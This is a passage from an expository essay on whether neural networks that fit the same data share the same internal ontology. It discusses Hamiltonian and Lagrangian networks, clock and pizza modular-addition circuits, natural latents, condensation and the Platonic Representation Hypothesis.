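The choice of inputs largely explains this advantage. Hamilton's rule applies to position and momentum, but these networks received position and velocity. For an ordinary spring, momentum is mass times velocity, so the difference is harmless. *Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this relation fails in many datasets, and it fails for objects moving close to the speed of light. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates prevent the Hamiltonian description from fitting well. On the harder systems, then, only one of the two descriptions could still fit the data, and the networks moved towards it. With momentum as an input, the Hamiltonian might have done just as well.

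The inputs do not fully explain the shift, which according to Fu and colleagues began with the gravitational system, where momentum still equals velocity in the units they used and both rules are exact. They also do not explain why over 90% of networks started out Hamiltonian, given that Hamilton's rule leaves the sign of $T$ free. Something in the network's design or training must have favoured one of two exactly tied options, but the experiment does not identify it.

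A different learner might have had other options. These networks had to express every theory through the rates of change of one function, and they saw only the current position and velocity, so they could not have fitted an ellipse to past positions, as the long-context transformer seems to have done. Fu and colleagues tried a few networks with convolutions or attention, but training was much less stable, and they leave a proper comparison of architectures to future work.

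Even learners that all preferred Lagrangians could choose different ones. For instance, adding $xy$ to the spring's Lagrangian adds $y$ to both $S_x$ and $S_{xy}\,y$. These changes cancel in Lagrange's rule, so the acceleration is still $-x$. *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for motion around a black hole, where the learned Lagrangian depended slightly on the orbiting object's direction from the black hole, although this dependence was not apparent in the predicted paths.

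## Telling a different ontology from a different notation

The last premise of the argument from simplicity is that learners that choose the same hypothesis represent the world in the same terms. Internal differences between two models may not refute this premise, because the models may differ only in notation. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer show different numbers at every temperature except −40, but they measure the same thing. The premise is doubtful only if models that make the same predictions can differ in more than notation.

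### What a translation has to preserve

A first test of whether two models differ only in notation is whether each lets us calculate every quantity in the other. Celsius and Fahrenheit pass this test, but a model that tracks a gear's speed and temperature and one that tracks only its speed fail, because we can't calculate the temperature from the speed. The translation must also preserve predictions, and renaming outputs, for example by flipping every bit after the tenth, doesn't do that.

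Passing this test is not enough, because a long enough table can match almost anything. If two models each have 1,000 internal states, writing down an arbitrary pairing of those states takes about 8,500 bits, while the formula for converting temperatures takes perhaps a few dozen. A shorter translation is stronger evidence that the models differ only in notation. The translation's length depends on the language used to write it, but switching between compact languages changes the length by at most hundreds of bits, so a gap of thousands should remain.

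A short translation between two models can still mix their parts. Suppose one model of the gear stores its speed $s$ and temperature $t$ (in suitable units), and another stores $s + t$ and $s - t$. Half the sum of the second model's numbers is the speed, and half their difference is the temperature, so translation is easy in both directions. But no single number in the second model stands for speed, and changing the speed alone requires changing both numbers. A translation preserves the parts if each quantity in one model depends on one quantity in the other, or at most a few.

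The remaining test is to give both models the same change or the same new task and see whether they respond alike. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a similar distinction, noting that two representations can be observationally equivalent and still give different results when someone intervenes. This test matters most in practice, because a difference that changes what a learner does next is more than a difference in notation.

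### Hamilton and Lagrange on a spring

For a weight of mass $m$ with position $x$ and velocity $v$, on a spring of stiffness $k$, the Lagrangian is

$$L = \tfrac12 mv^2 - \tfrac12 kx^2.$$

To translate it into Hamilton's terms, one first calculates the momentum $p$, the rate at which $L$ changes with $v$. Here $p = mv$. The Hamiltonian is then

$$H = pv - L = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 kx^2.$$

The way back is just as short. The velocity is the rate at which $H$ changes with $p$, and $L = pv - H$.

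When $m = 2$, $k = 8$, $x = 1$ and $v = 3$, the energy of motion is 9 and the stored energy is 4, so $L = 5$. The momentum is 6 and $H = 36/4 + 4 = 13$. Converting back from the momentum and $H$ gives $v = 6/2 = 3$ and $L = 18 - 13 = 5$. Both descriptions give an acceleration of −4.

The translation also preserves the parts, matching position to position, velocity to momentum, and each of the two energies to itself. It works only when each momentum corresponds to exactly one velocity, as it does for the spring and most textbook systems. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites the two formulations as theories that posit different entities but make identical predictions. For the spring, "different notation" seems a better description. If so, a network that switched from one formulation to the other on this system, as some appeared to in the experiments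 on learned mechanics, need not have changed its ontology.

Some of the quantities also depend on which of several equivalent Lagrangians a learner uses. Adding $xv$ to the Lagrangian changes the momentum from $mv = 6$ to $mv + x = 7$ without affecting the motion. The Hamiltonian, rewritten in terms of the new momentum, still equals 13. Two learners can therefore disagree about whether the momentum is 6 or 7 without disagreeing about anything in the world.

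The two descriptions do differ slightly in how they adapt. Suppose a lump of mass 2 sticks to the moving weight. The smallest change to either model is to replace $m = 2$ with $m = 4$. In Lagrange's description this keeps the velocity at 3, which is right if the lump was already moving alongside the weight. In Hamilton's it keeps the momentum at 6, so the velocity falls to 1.5, which is right if the lump was at rest. Either description can handle both cases with one more line of working, but a learner that prefers small changes might guess differently depending on which it used.

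### The clock and the pizza

Neural networks come with no explanation of their notation, so researchers have to reconstruct it. Their favourite test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found what they took to be two different algorithms.

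Both begin by placing each number $t$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wt, \sin wt)$, where $w$ is some whole number of 59ths of a full turn. What Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm then adds the two angles, using the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described this method. It requires the network to multiply quantities that come from different inputs, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do.

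The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this by doubling the midpoint's angle. The table shows examples on a 12-hour dial, with angles measured from 12 o'clock.

| Pair | Sum | Angle of midpoint | Angle doubled | Distance from centre |
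|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 30° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 15° | 30° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 30° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | None | None | 0 |

An angle of 30° is 1 o'clock, so the first three answers are right. To double the angle, the network can use the approximation $\cos 2u \approx |\cos u| - |\sin u|$, which requires absolute values but no multiplication. Ordinary ReLU units can compute an absolute value easily.

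The last row shows the algorithm's weakness. The midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the dial is the centre, which is on every line. A dial with 59 positions has only near opposites, and the networks handled these by using several circles with different spacings. One pizza network was 91.4% accurate with three circles, but its accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle. A clock network with three circles scored 100%.

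The scores for each possible answer $c$ also differ:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes a pizza network less confident when the inputs are far apart. The two algorithms therefore choose the same answer but assign it different probabilities, so they are tied only if the probabilities are ignored.

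Zhong and colleagues could shift which algorithm networks learned by changing how much attention could vary with the input. With fixed attention, the networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and with ordinary attention, mostly the clock. Wider networks needed more variable attention before they switched to the clock. By a strict measure, however, only about a third of the one-layer transformers used circles. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

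### Whether both belong to one family

Two later papers by an overlapping group argue that these networks have more in common than their names suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both groups.

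This method cannot work exactly with 59, which is prime, but each circle in a network does something similar. The nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 on a circle where each step of 1 moves 17 places, and 20 and 39 on a circle where it moves 3 places. A unit that responds to one region of a circle therefore picks out a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, and the correct answer is the number that scores well on every circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial, and the networks they trained fit this pattern. They also replaced the units of clock, pizza and simpler networks with fitted waves, and in most settings the networks still answered perfectly.

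This is good evidence that the networks share a strategy, but sharing a strategy does not give us a translation between them. McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy to a general search procedure that different programs can carry out with different data structures, and they allow that very different clock and pizza circuits could implement it. Two networks may also use different circles. The translation is then short, since multiplying every angle on the first circle above by 21 gives the second. But the networks would make different mistakes, because noise would make the first confuse 0 with 7 and the second confuse 0 with 20.

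Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that the networks classed as clocks were really pizzas in their first layer of units. They model the total input to each unit as

$$\cos(wa + \phi_a) + \cos(wb + \phi_b),$$

where $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are offsets the network has learned. If the two offsets are equal in every unit, the whole group of units depends on just two numbers, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. These are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, multiplied by two, and the possible values fill a disc. If the offsets are unrelated, the group depends on all four sines and cosines separately, and the values form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A pure clock is impossible in either case.

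They then checked networks released by Zhong and colleagues. For both the clock and the pizza, two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group of units they examined. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, transformers with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention had almost the same distribution of offsets. A simpler network that received its two inputs side by side, instead of added together, learned the torus.

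The evidence about the first layer is convincing, and it corrects the idea that attention led to a completely different algorithm. The outputs may still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's score is of the distance between the inputs. They got 0.17 for their main pizza example and 0.85 for their clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find some dependence on this distance in clocks too, so pizzas and clocks may differ only in degree.

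Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the torus in the same family as the disc, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs produces the disc. The disc cannot be converted back into the torus, because a midpoint on a dial with 59 positions determines which two numbers went in, but not which came first. Both networks can still add perfectly, since addition does not depend on the order. But if someone kept the first layer and trained new layers on top of it to subtract, the torus would contain the information the new layers need, while a perfect disc could not distinguish 10 − 3 from 3 − 10. By the test of adaptation, then, the two representations differ in more than notation.

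### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks that give the same output for every possible input can differ even more. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and one can also display each internal unit's activity as a picture.

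One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks' weights and gradually added new units. Nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same calculation. They then gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

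The evolved network becomes symmetrical in its early layers and uses the same calculation for the left and right sides of the skull. It contains only 24 distinct internal pictures. The trained network contains many more, often with fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. Its symmetry appears only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth without affecting much else, and another made the skull wink. Most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture with no obvious meaning and usually broke its symmetry. The published examples are the best from each network, but they also released the full set.

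The trained network may still contain the same parts as the evolved one in a scrambled form, like the gear model that stores $s + t$ and $s - t$. Kumar and colleagues looked for such parts by recombining the units' activity and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. This makes a simple scrambling unlikely, though it does not rule out every recombination.

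The comparison also favours the evolved network because Picbreeder's users chose among images produced by small changes to a network, so networks whose small changes looked interesting to people were more likely to have descendants. A network trained to copy a single picture had no such pressure, and it could not learn from one skull that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a better organised network, but leave this for future work. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced larger networks than the originals. The lack of a fixed goal may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

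Even so, if two networks with the same output have chosen the same hypothesis, the skulls are evidence against the premise that learners who choose the same hypothesis also share an ontology. Gradient descent also reached a messy solution here, although a tidier one with the same layout existed.

### Many explanations of one network

These comparisons assume that each network has one correct internal description. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

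There are several ways to build this function from simpler steps, such as "at least one, but not both" and "only the first, or only the second".

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same answer, so they are tied. But the first method's intermediate steps are the same for inputs 0, 1 as for 1, 0, while the second's are the same for 0, 0 as for 1, 1. Each method discards something that the other keeps, so neither can be translated into the other. Simplicity does not help much to break the tie. Written with "and", "or" and "not", each formula mentions the inputs four times, so Jacob Feldman's measure gives them the same complexity.

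Looking inside a network may not show which method it uses. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits, parts of the network that compute the function correctly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label every unit in a circuit with a logical step consistent with its activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They tested each candidate by replacing the activity of some units with their activity on a different input and checking that the network's answer changed as the algorithm required. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

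The problem grew with network size. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These totals probably exaggerate the number of different ontologies. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of units as two explanations, and a network with spare units will contain many overlapping circuits. But if even two incompatible algorithms pass a strict test, whether two networks share an ontology may depend on which description of each one a researcher finds. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit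 is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell avoid having to find the right description of a network by asking what must be true of any model that explains the same observations. Their agents Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each explains them with a hidden variable, or latent. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions.

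The first is mediation. Once someone knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The second is redundancy. Either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. It can be worked out from any sizeable part of the gas, and apart from their shared temperature, the detailed motions in two distant parts are practically unrelated.

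Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. These two quantities are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

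Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural, because Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$, and by the same reasoning a function of $X_2$. If both agents have natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it in two batches of nine. Alice's latent is the kind of coin. It satisfies mediation exactly, because the tosses are independent once the kind is known. It nearly satisfies redundancy, because guessing the kind from the majority result in either batch is wrong only about once in 1,100 draws. On average, one batch leaves about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the kind.

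Bob's latent is the mint that made the coin. Two mints make the first kind of coin and two make the second. Bob's variable determines Alice's, as the theorem requires, but Alice cannot work out the mint from hers. The mint is not a natural latent, because no number of tosses can tell apart two mints that make the same kind of coin.

The theorem also covers approximate cases, where the errors add up. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who tosses a coin 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats the process. The coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair, so the bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

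The proof doesn't use program length, a reference machine or a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Alice and Bob could measure simplicity in opposite ways and the theorem would still hold. It assumes instead that they agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide them into $X_1$ and $X_2$. In Wentworth and Lorell's story about the customer and the bartender, the basis for agreement is that both measure simplicity on the same machine.

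The guarantee is also weaker than a shared ontology. It ensures that a translation exists, but the translation may be long or hard to find, and Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's. It also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they often will, because a natural latent contains the least information needed to explain how the observations are connected, which suits a learner with limited capacity.

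### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent requires a fact that each observation always reveals and that accounts for all of the connection between them. Many pairs of observations have no such fact. If each batch is a single toss of a coin from the same bag, two heads have a probability of 41%, two tails 41%, and each mixed result 9%. Since every combination is possible, the only fact that each toss always reveals is one that never varies, and such a fact cannot explain why the tosses usually match.

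Alice can still explain the tosses by the kind of coin. Bob can say instead that the first toss is fair and that the second copies it 82% of the time, which gives the same four probabilities. Alice can't work out how the first toss landed from the kind of coin, and Bob has a 10% chance of being wrong if he infers the kind from how the first toss landed, so neither latent determines the other. If no one can ever observe more than two tosses, the tie is exact and no translation exists.

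With nine tosses in each batch, this freedom mostly disappears. Bob can still use the whole first batch as his latent, but that batch nearly always shows which kind of coin it is. More evidence of the right sort can therefore bring two ontologies closer together.

The constant velocity of Newton's universe, if it has one, fails the redundancy condition however much data the learners collect. In such cases the theorem does not guarantee that learners will agree, so any agreement has to come from something else they share, such as a preference for the same kind of simplicity.

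### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, covers more complicated patterns of overlap. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, compares the theory's goals and methods with those of natural latents, and contrasts it with Claude Shannon's work on codes, in which one has to encode all the information at once. According to *Condensation and relevance*, ordinary compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate pieces so that a typical question requires only a few of them.

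Suppose three notebooks contain the same date, and the first two also contain the same randomly chosen number from 0 to 99. The three together have no natural latent, because the date is the only information found in all of them, and it doesn't explain why the first two contain the same number. Condensation allows a separate latent for each group of observations, so the date can be the latent for all three notebooks and the number the latent for the first two. In a perfect condensation, any one notebook in a group determines that group's latent, which is the redundancy condition again.

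*Elementary condensation* describes the central claim as roughly that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts. *Research directions in condensation* calls the relevant result the objectivity theorem. The agreement allows some differences in notation. For example, one agent might store the random number, while another stores the number plus the day of the month, starting again at 0 after 99. Each needs the date to translate the other's entry. In the exact case, the theory matches each latent together with the more widely shared latents above it, not each latent separately.

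Condensation favours short descriptions, but it measures their length by Shannon's entropy, which depends on the probabilities of the observations and not on a reference machine. Like natural latents, it therefore requires agents to agree on probabilities and on what counts as a separate observation, rather than on a measure of simplicity. An agent that treated the three notebooks as one long document would have no reason to separate the date from the number.

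## Whether capable models come to represent the world alike

Real networks seldom meet the exact conditions of the theorems about natural latents and condensation, so researchers have also measured how similar their representations are. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for agreement. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Images and captions correspond to the shadows, and larger networks supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

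By late 2026 several groups had repeated the measurements, and their results supported a narrower claim. Networks trained separately on images and on text group things into similar broad categories, with a match well above chance, but they match much less closely in fine detail. The evidence that simplicity causes the similarity is weak.

### Counting shared neighbours

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so researchers measure the distances between points within each network and compare those distances across the two.

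| Animal | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog | 0 | Dog |
| Dog | 1 | Cat | 2 | Wolf |
| Wolf | 3 | Dog | 3 | Dog |
| Trout | 10 | Shark | 50 | Shark |
| Shark | 14 | Trout | 51 | Trout |

The models pick the same nearest neighbour for four of the five animals, which gives a score of 0.8. Shuffling one model's animals at random would give 0.25 on average, since each animal has four possible neighbours. In general, if $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in each model, the score for $n$ inputs is

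$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

This score ignores how far away the neighbours are. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the models' complete tables of similarities. It reaches 1 only if every distance in one model is the same multiple of the corresponding distance in the other. For points on a line, CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation, which is 0.93 here, mainly because both models leave a wide gap between the land animals and the fish.

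For each input, Huh and colleagues found the ten other inputs that each model represented most similarly, then counted how many of these neighbours two models shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 image tasks shared more neighbours with one another. The researchers also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours in ten, against about 0.1 in ten expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

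### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The first is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. The second is that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. The third, and the only one that relies on simplicity, is that deep networks favour simple solutions, which would stop two large networks from reaching the same answers in different and needlessly complicated ways.

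All three predict that larger and more capable networks will be more alike, so the trend is not evidence for one over the others. The 78 vision models differed in size, data and training method at once. Many were small networks that had each learned from a different set of real or synthetic images, so the weaker models' representations may have differed partly because of their data. A cleaner experiment would vary only the strength of the simplicity bias and keep size, data and tasks fixed. Mingard and colleagues did something close to this with tanh networks, but they measured errors, not whether the networks' representations matched.

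Some evidence favours capacity over simplicity as the explanation for similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* found that wider networks had more similar representations. Teney and colleagues found that width made no difference to the complexity of the functions that random networks compute, so the simplicity bias they measured would not explain this result. Training could still add a simplicity bias that depends on width.

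The same paper also explains why good performance does not guarantee similar representations. Two networks could arrange ten classes of image around a circle in different orders, so that different classes are neighbours. As both networks become more confident, each gives nearly all the probability to the right class. Their predictions therefore converge, but the arrangements stay as different as before. Some real classifiers of small photographs also had clearly dissimilar representations despite similar accuracy, apparently for much the same reason.

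### Agreement without a preference for simplicity

Huh and colleagues' own mathematical argument does not need simplicity. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. In an idealised world, such a learner ends up with a similarity between observations $a$ and $b$ of

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

up to a constant. If two things each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they co-occur five times as often as chance would predict, and their similarity is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one caption, the probabilities are the same for images and captions, and so are the similarities. As with natural latents, the agreement comes from shared probabilities.

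Even in such a world, the training objective matters. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that two contrastive learners with different objectives can rank all distances in the same order and still produce different distances. Real image and text models differ in more than this, since beyond a simple rescaling, a consistent stretching of distances typically accounts for only about 0.1% of the difference between them.

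A second argument is that networks can compute the same function yet represent inputs differently. Suppose a hidden layer stores two numbers, and three inputs lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second input is nearest to the first. If the layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10, the output stays the same for every input, but the second input moves to (10, 0) and the third is now nearest to the first. There are infinitely many changes of this kind, so most networks that fit the data equally well represent the inputs differently.

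Yet training can select networks that do. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Ordinary training estimates the error from a few examples at a time, which makes its steps noisy. To a first approximation, it then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one example, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla\ell$ measures how steeply the error changes with the weights. Ziyin and Chuang prove that networks that minimise this sum match in every layer, apart from rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive the inputs in different linear encodings. Since all the solutions compute the same function, a preference for simpler functions cannot be what selects the matching ones. One could call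 a small gradient a kind of simplicity, but it belongs to the way a network stores a function, not to the function.

Huh and colleagues list weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as a possible source of simplicity bias, but Ziyin and Chuang show that it prevents perfect agreement in their model. Shi and colleagues found the opposite in linear autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed on distances at any finite training set size. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

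These results are compatible because Shi and colleagues' runs received data in the same form, while Ziyin and Chuang's networks received different encodings. The same penalty can therefore make the representations in two copies of a network converge, but keep them different in two networks that receive data from different sensors. However, both results concern linear networks, and several of Shi and colleagues' predictions failed in their tests on ordinary image networks.

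### Shared data and design

A plainer explanation is that people build these networks alike and train them on much the same material. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and that the available hardware favours certain designs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and reports that untrained models had more similar representations than trained ones. High similarity scores can therefore arise without any learning, though trained networks may be alike for a different reason.

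The models' designs alone can hardly explain the agreement between images and text. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. Every pair shared significantly more neighbours than it did after the examples were randomly shuffled, and shuffling doesn't change either model's design.

Shared data could explain the alignment between models, because photographs and text on the internet cover many of the same things. Ziyin and Chuang cite an earlier study in which networks trained on completely unrelated data did not align at all. In Huh and colleagues' experiments, the vision models with the highest alignment scores were CLIP models, which had learned from images paired with captions.

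This explanation is compatible with the hypothesis, in which the networks agree because all their data reflect the same world. But people choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so networks trained on those photographs and descriptions could agree because they have picked up human habits of attention. Learners with another source of data might not share those habits.

### Corrections for the size of the networks

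CKA can rise with the size of a network even when two representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that its chance level grows roughly in proportion to a representation's width (the number of values in it) divided by the number of inputs. The chance level for shared neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, where $k$ is the number of neighbours compared and $n$ is the number of inputs. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers and deeper networks have more pairs.

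To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the examples and found the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then replaced each score $s$ with

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on overall geometry or the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

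You et al. accept the point about distances but deny that the agreement is only local. They compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the points, and found that more capable models also shared more of these links. They then reduced the credit for a shared neighbour if its distance differed between the models. When a 10% difference removed about 60% of the credit, the average score fell to 39% of its original value. When a 1% difference removed about as much, it fell to 6%.

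The tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result. Every spanning tree includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared.

Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the threshold for the best pair, and it need not be the pair on which the models agree. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

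| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the middle or last layer was chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families. Whether models converge on overall geometry is therefore still an open question.

But the trends also depend on how researchers prepare the numbers. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large values before measuring distances. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in shared neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. If a few extreme values can reverse the trends, it is hard to treat either as a general law about larger models.

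### Larger collections of images

In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score between the vision model DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model may match a photo of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption to one about the same make of car.

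Part of this fall comes from the stricter test. As Shi and colleagues point out, the ten nearest of 15 million images are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead, the score stayed about the same. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections even when few neighbours were counted. Close agreement at this finer scale is therefore possible, but it is mostly missing between image models and text models.

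On a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions improved agreement between image and text models only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. This agreement reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on broad differences, but only 51–58% when measured by the full ranking of distances.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in 55 language models. When strength was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer and stronger models did not share more neighbours with DINOv2, contrary to the original trend. When it was measured by tests of common sense and text prediction, the trend partly continued. Capability beyond a certain level may therefore add little to the agreement, at least with this family of vision models.

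### Features in transformers and Mamba

Researchers can also compare what individual parts of a representation respond to. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. One feature might be active when the text mentions a date, for example. *Towards Universality* (2024) used this method to compare transformers with Mamba, a state-space model, and found that most features were similar. The two designs also had similar circuits for continuing a repeated pattern, with a small difference in how they line up neighbouring tokens.

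Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared a small Mamba with a small transformer, Pythia-70m, on 10 million tokens. There was no systematic divergence, and 99.98% of Mamba's features were towards the upper end of the overlap scale. This suggests that the two architectures lead to similar features, but both models were trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile, so the comparison does not show what would happen with different data.

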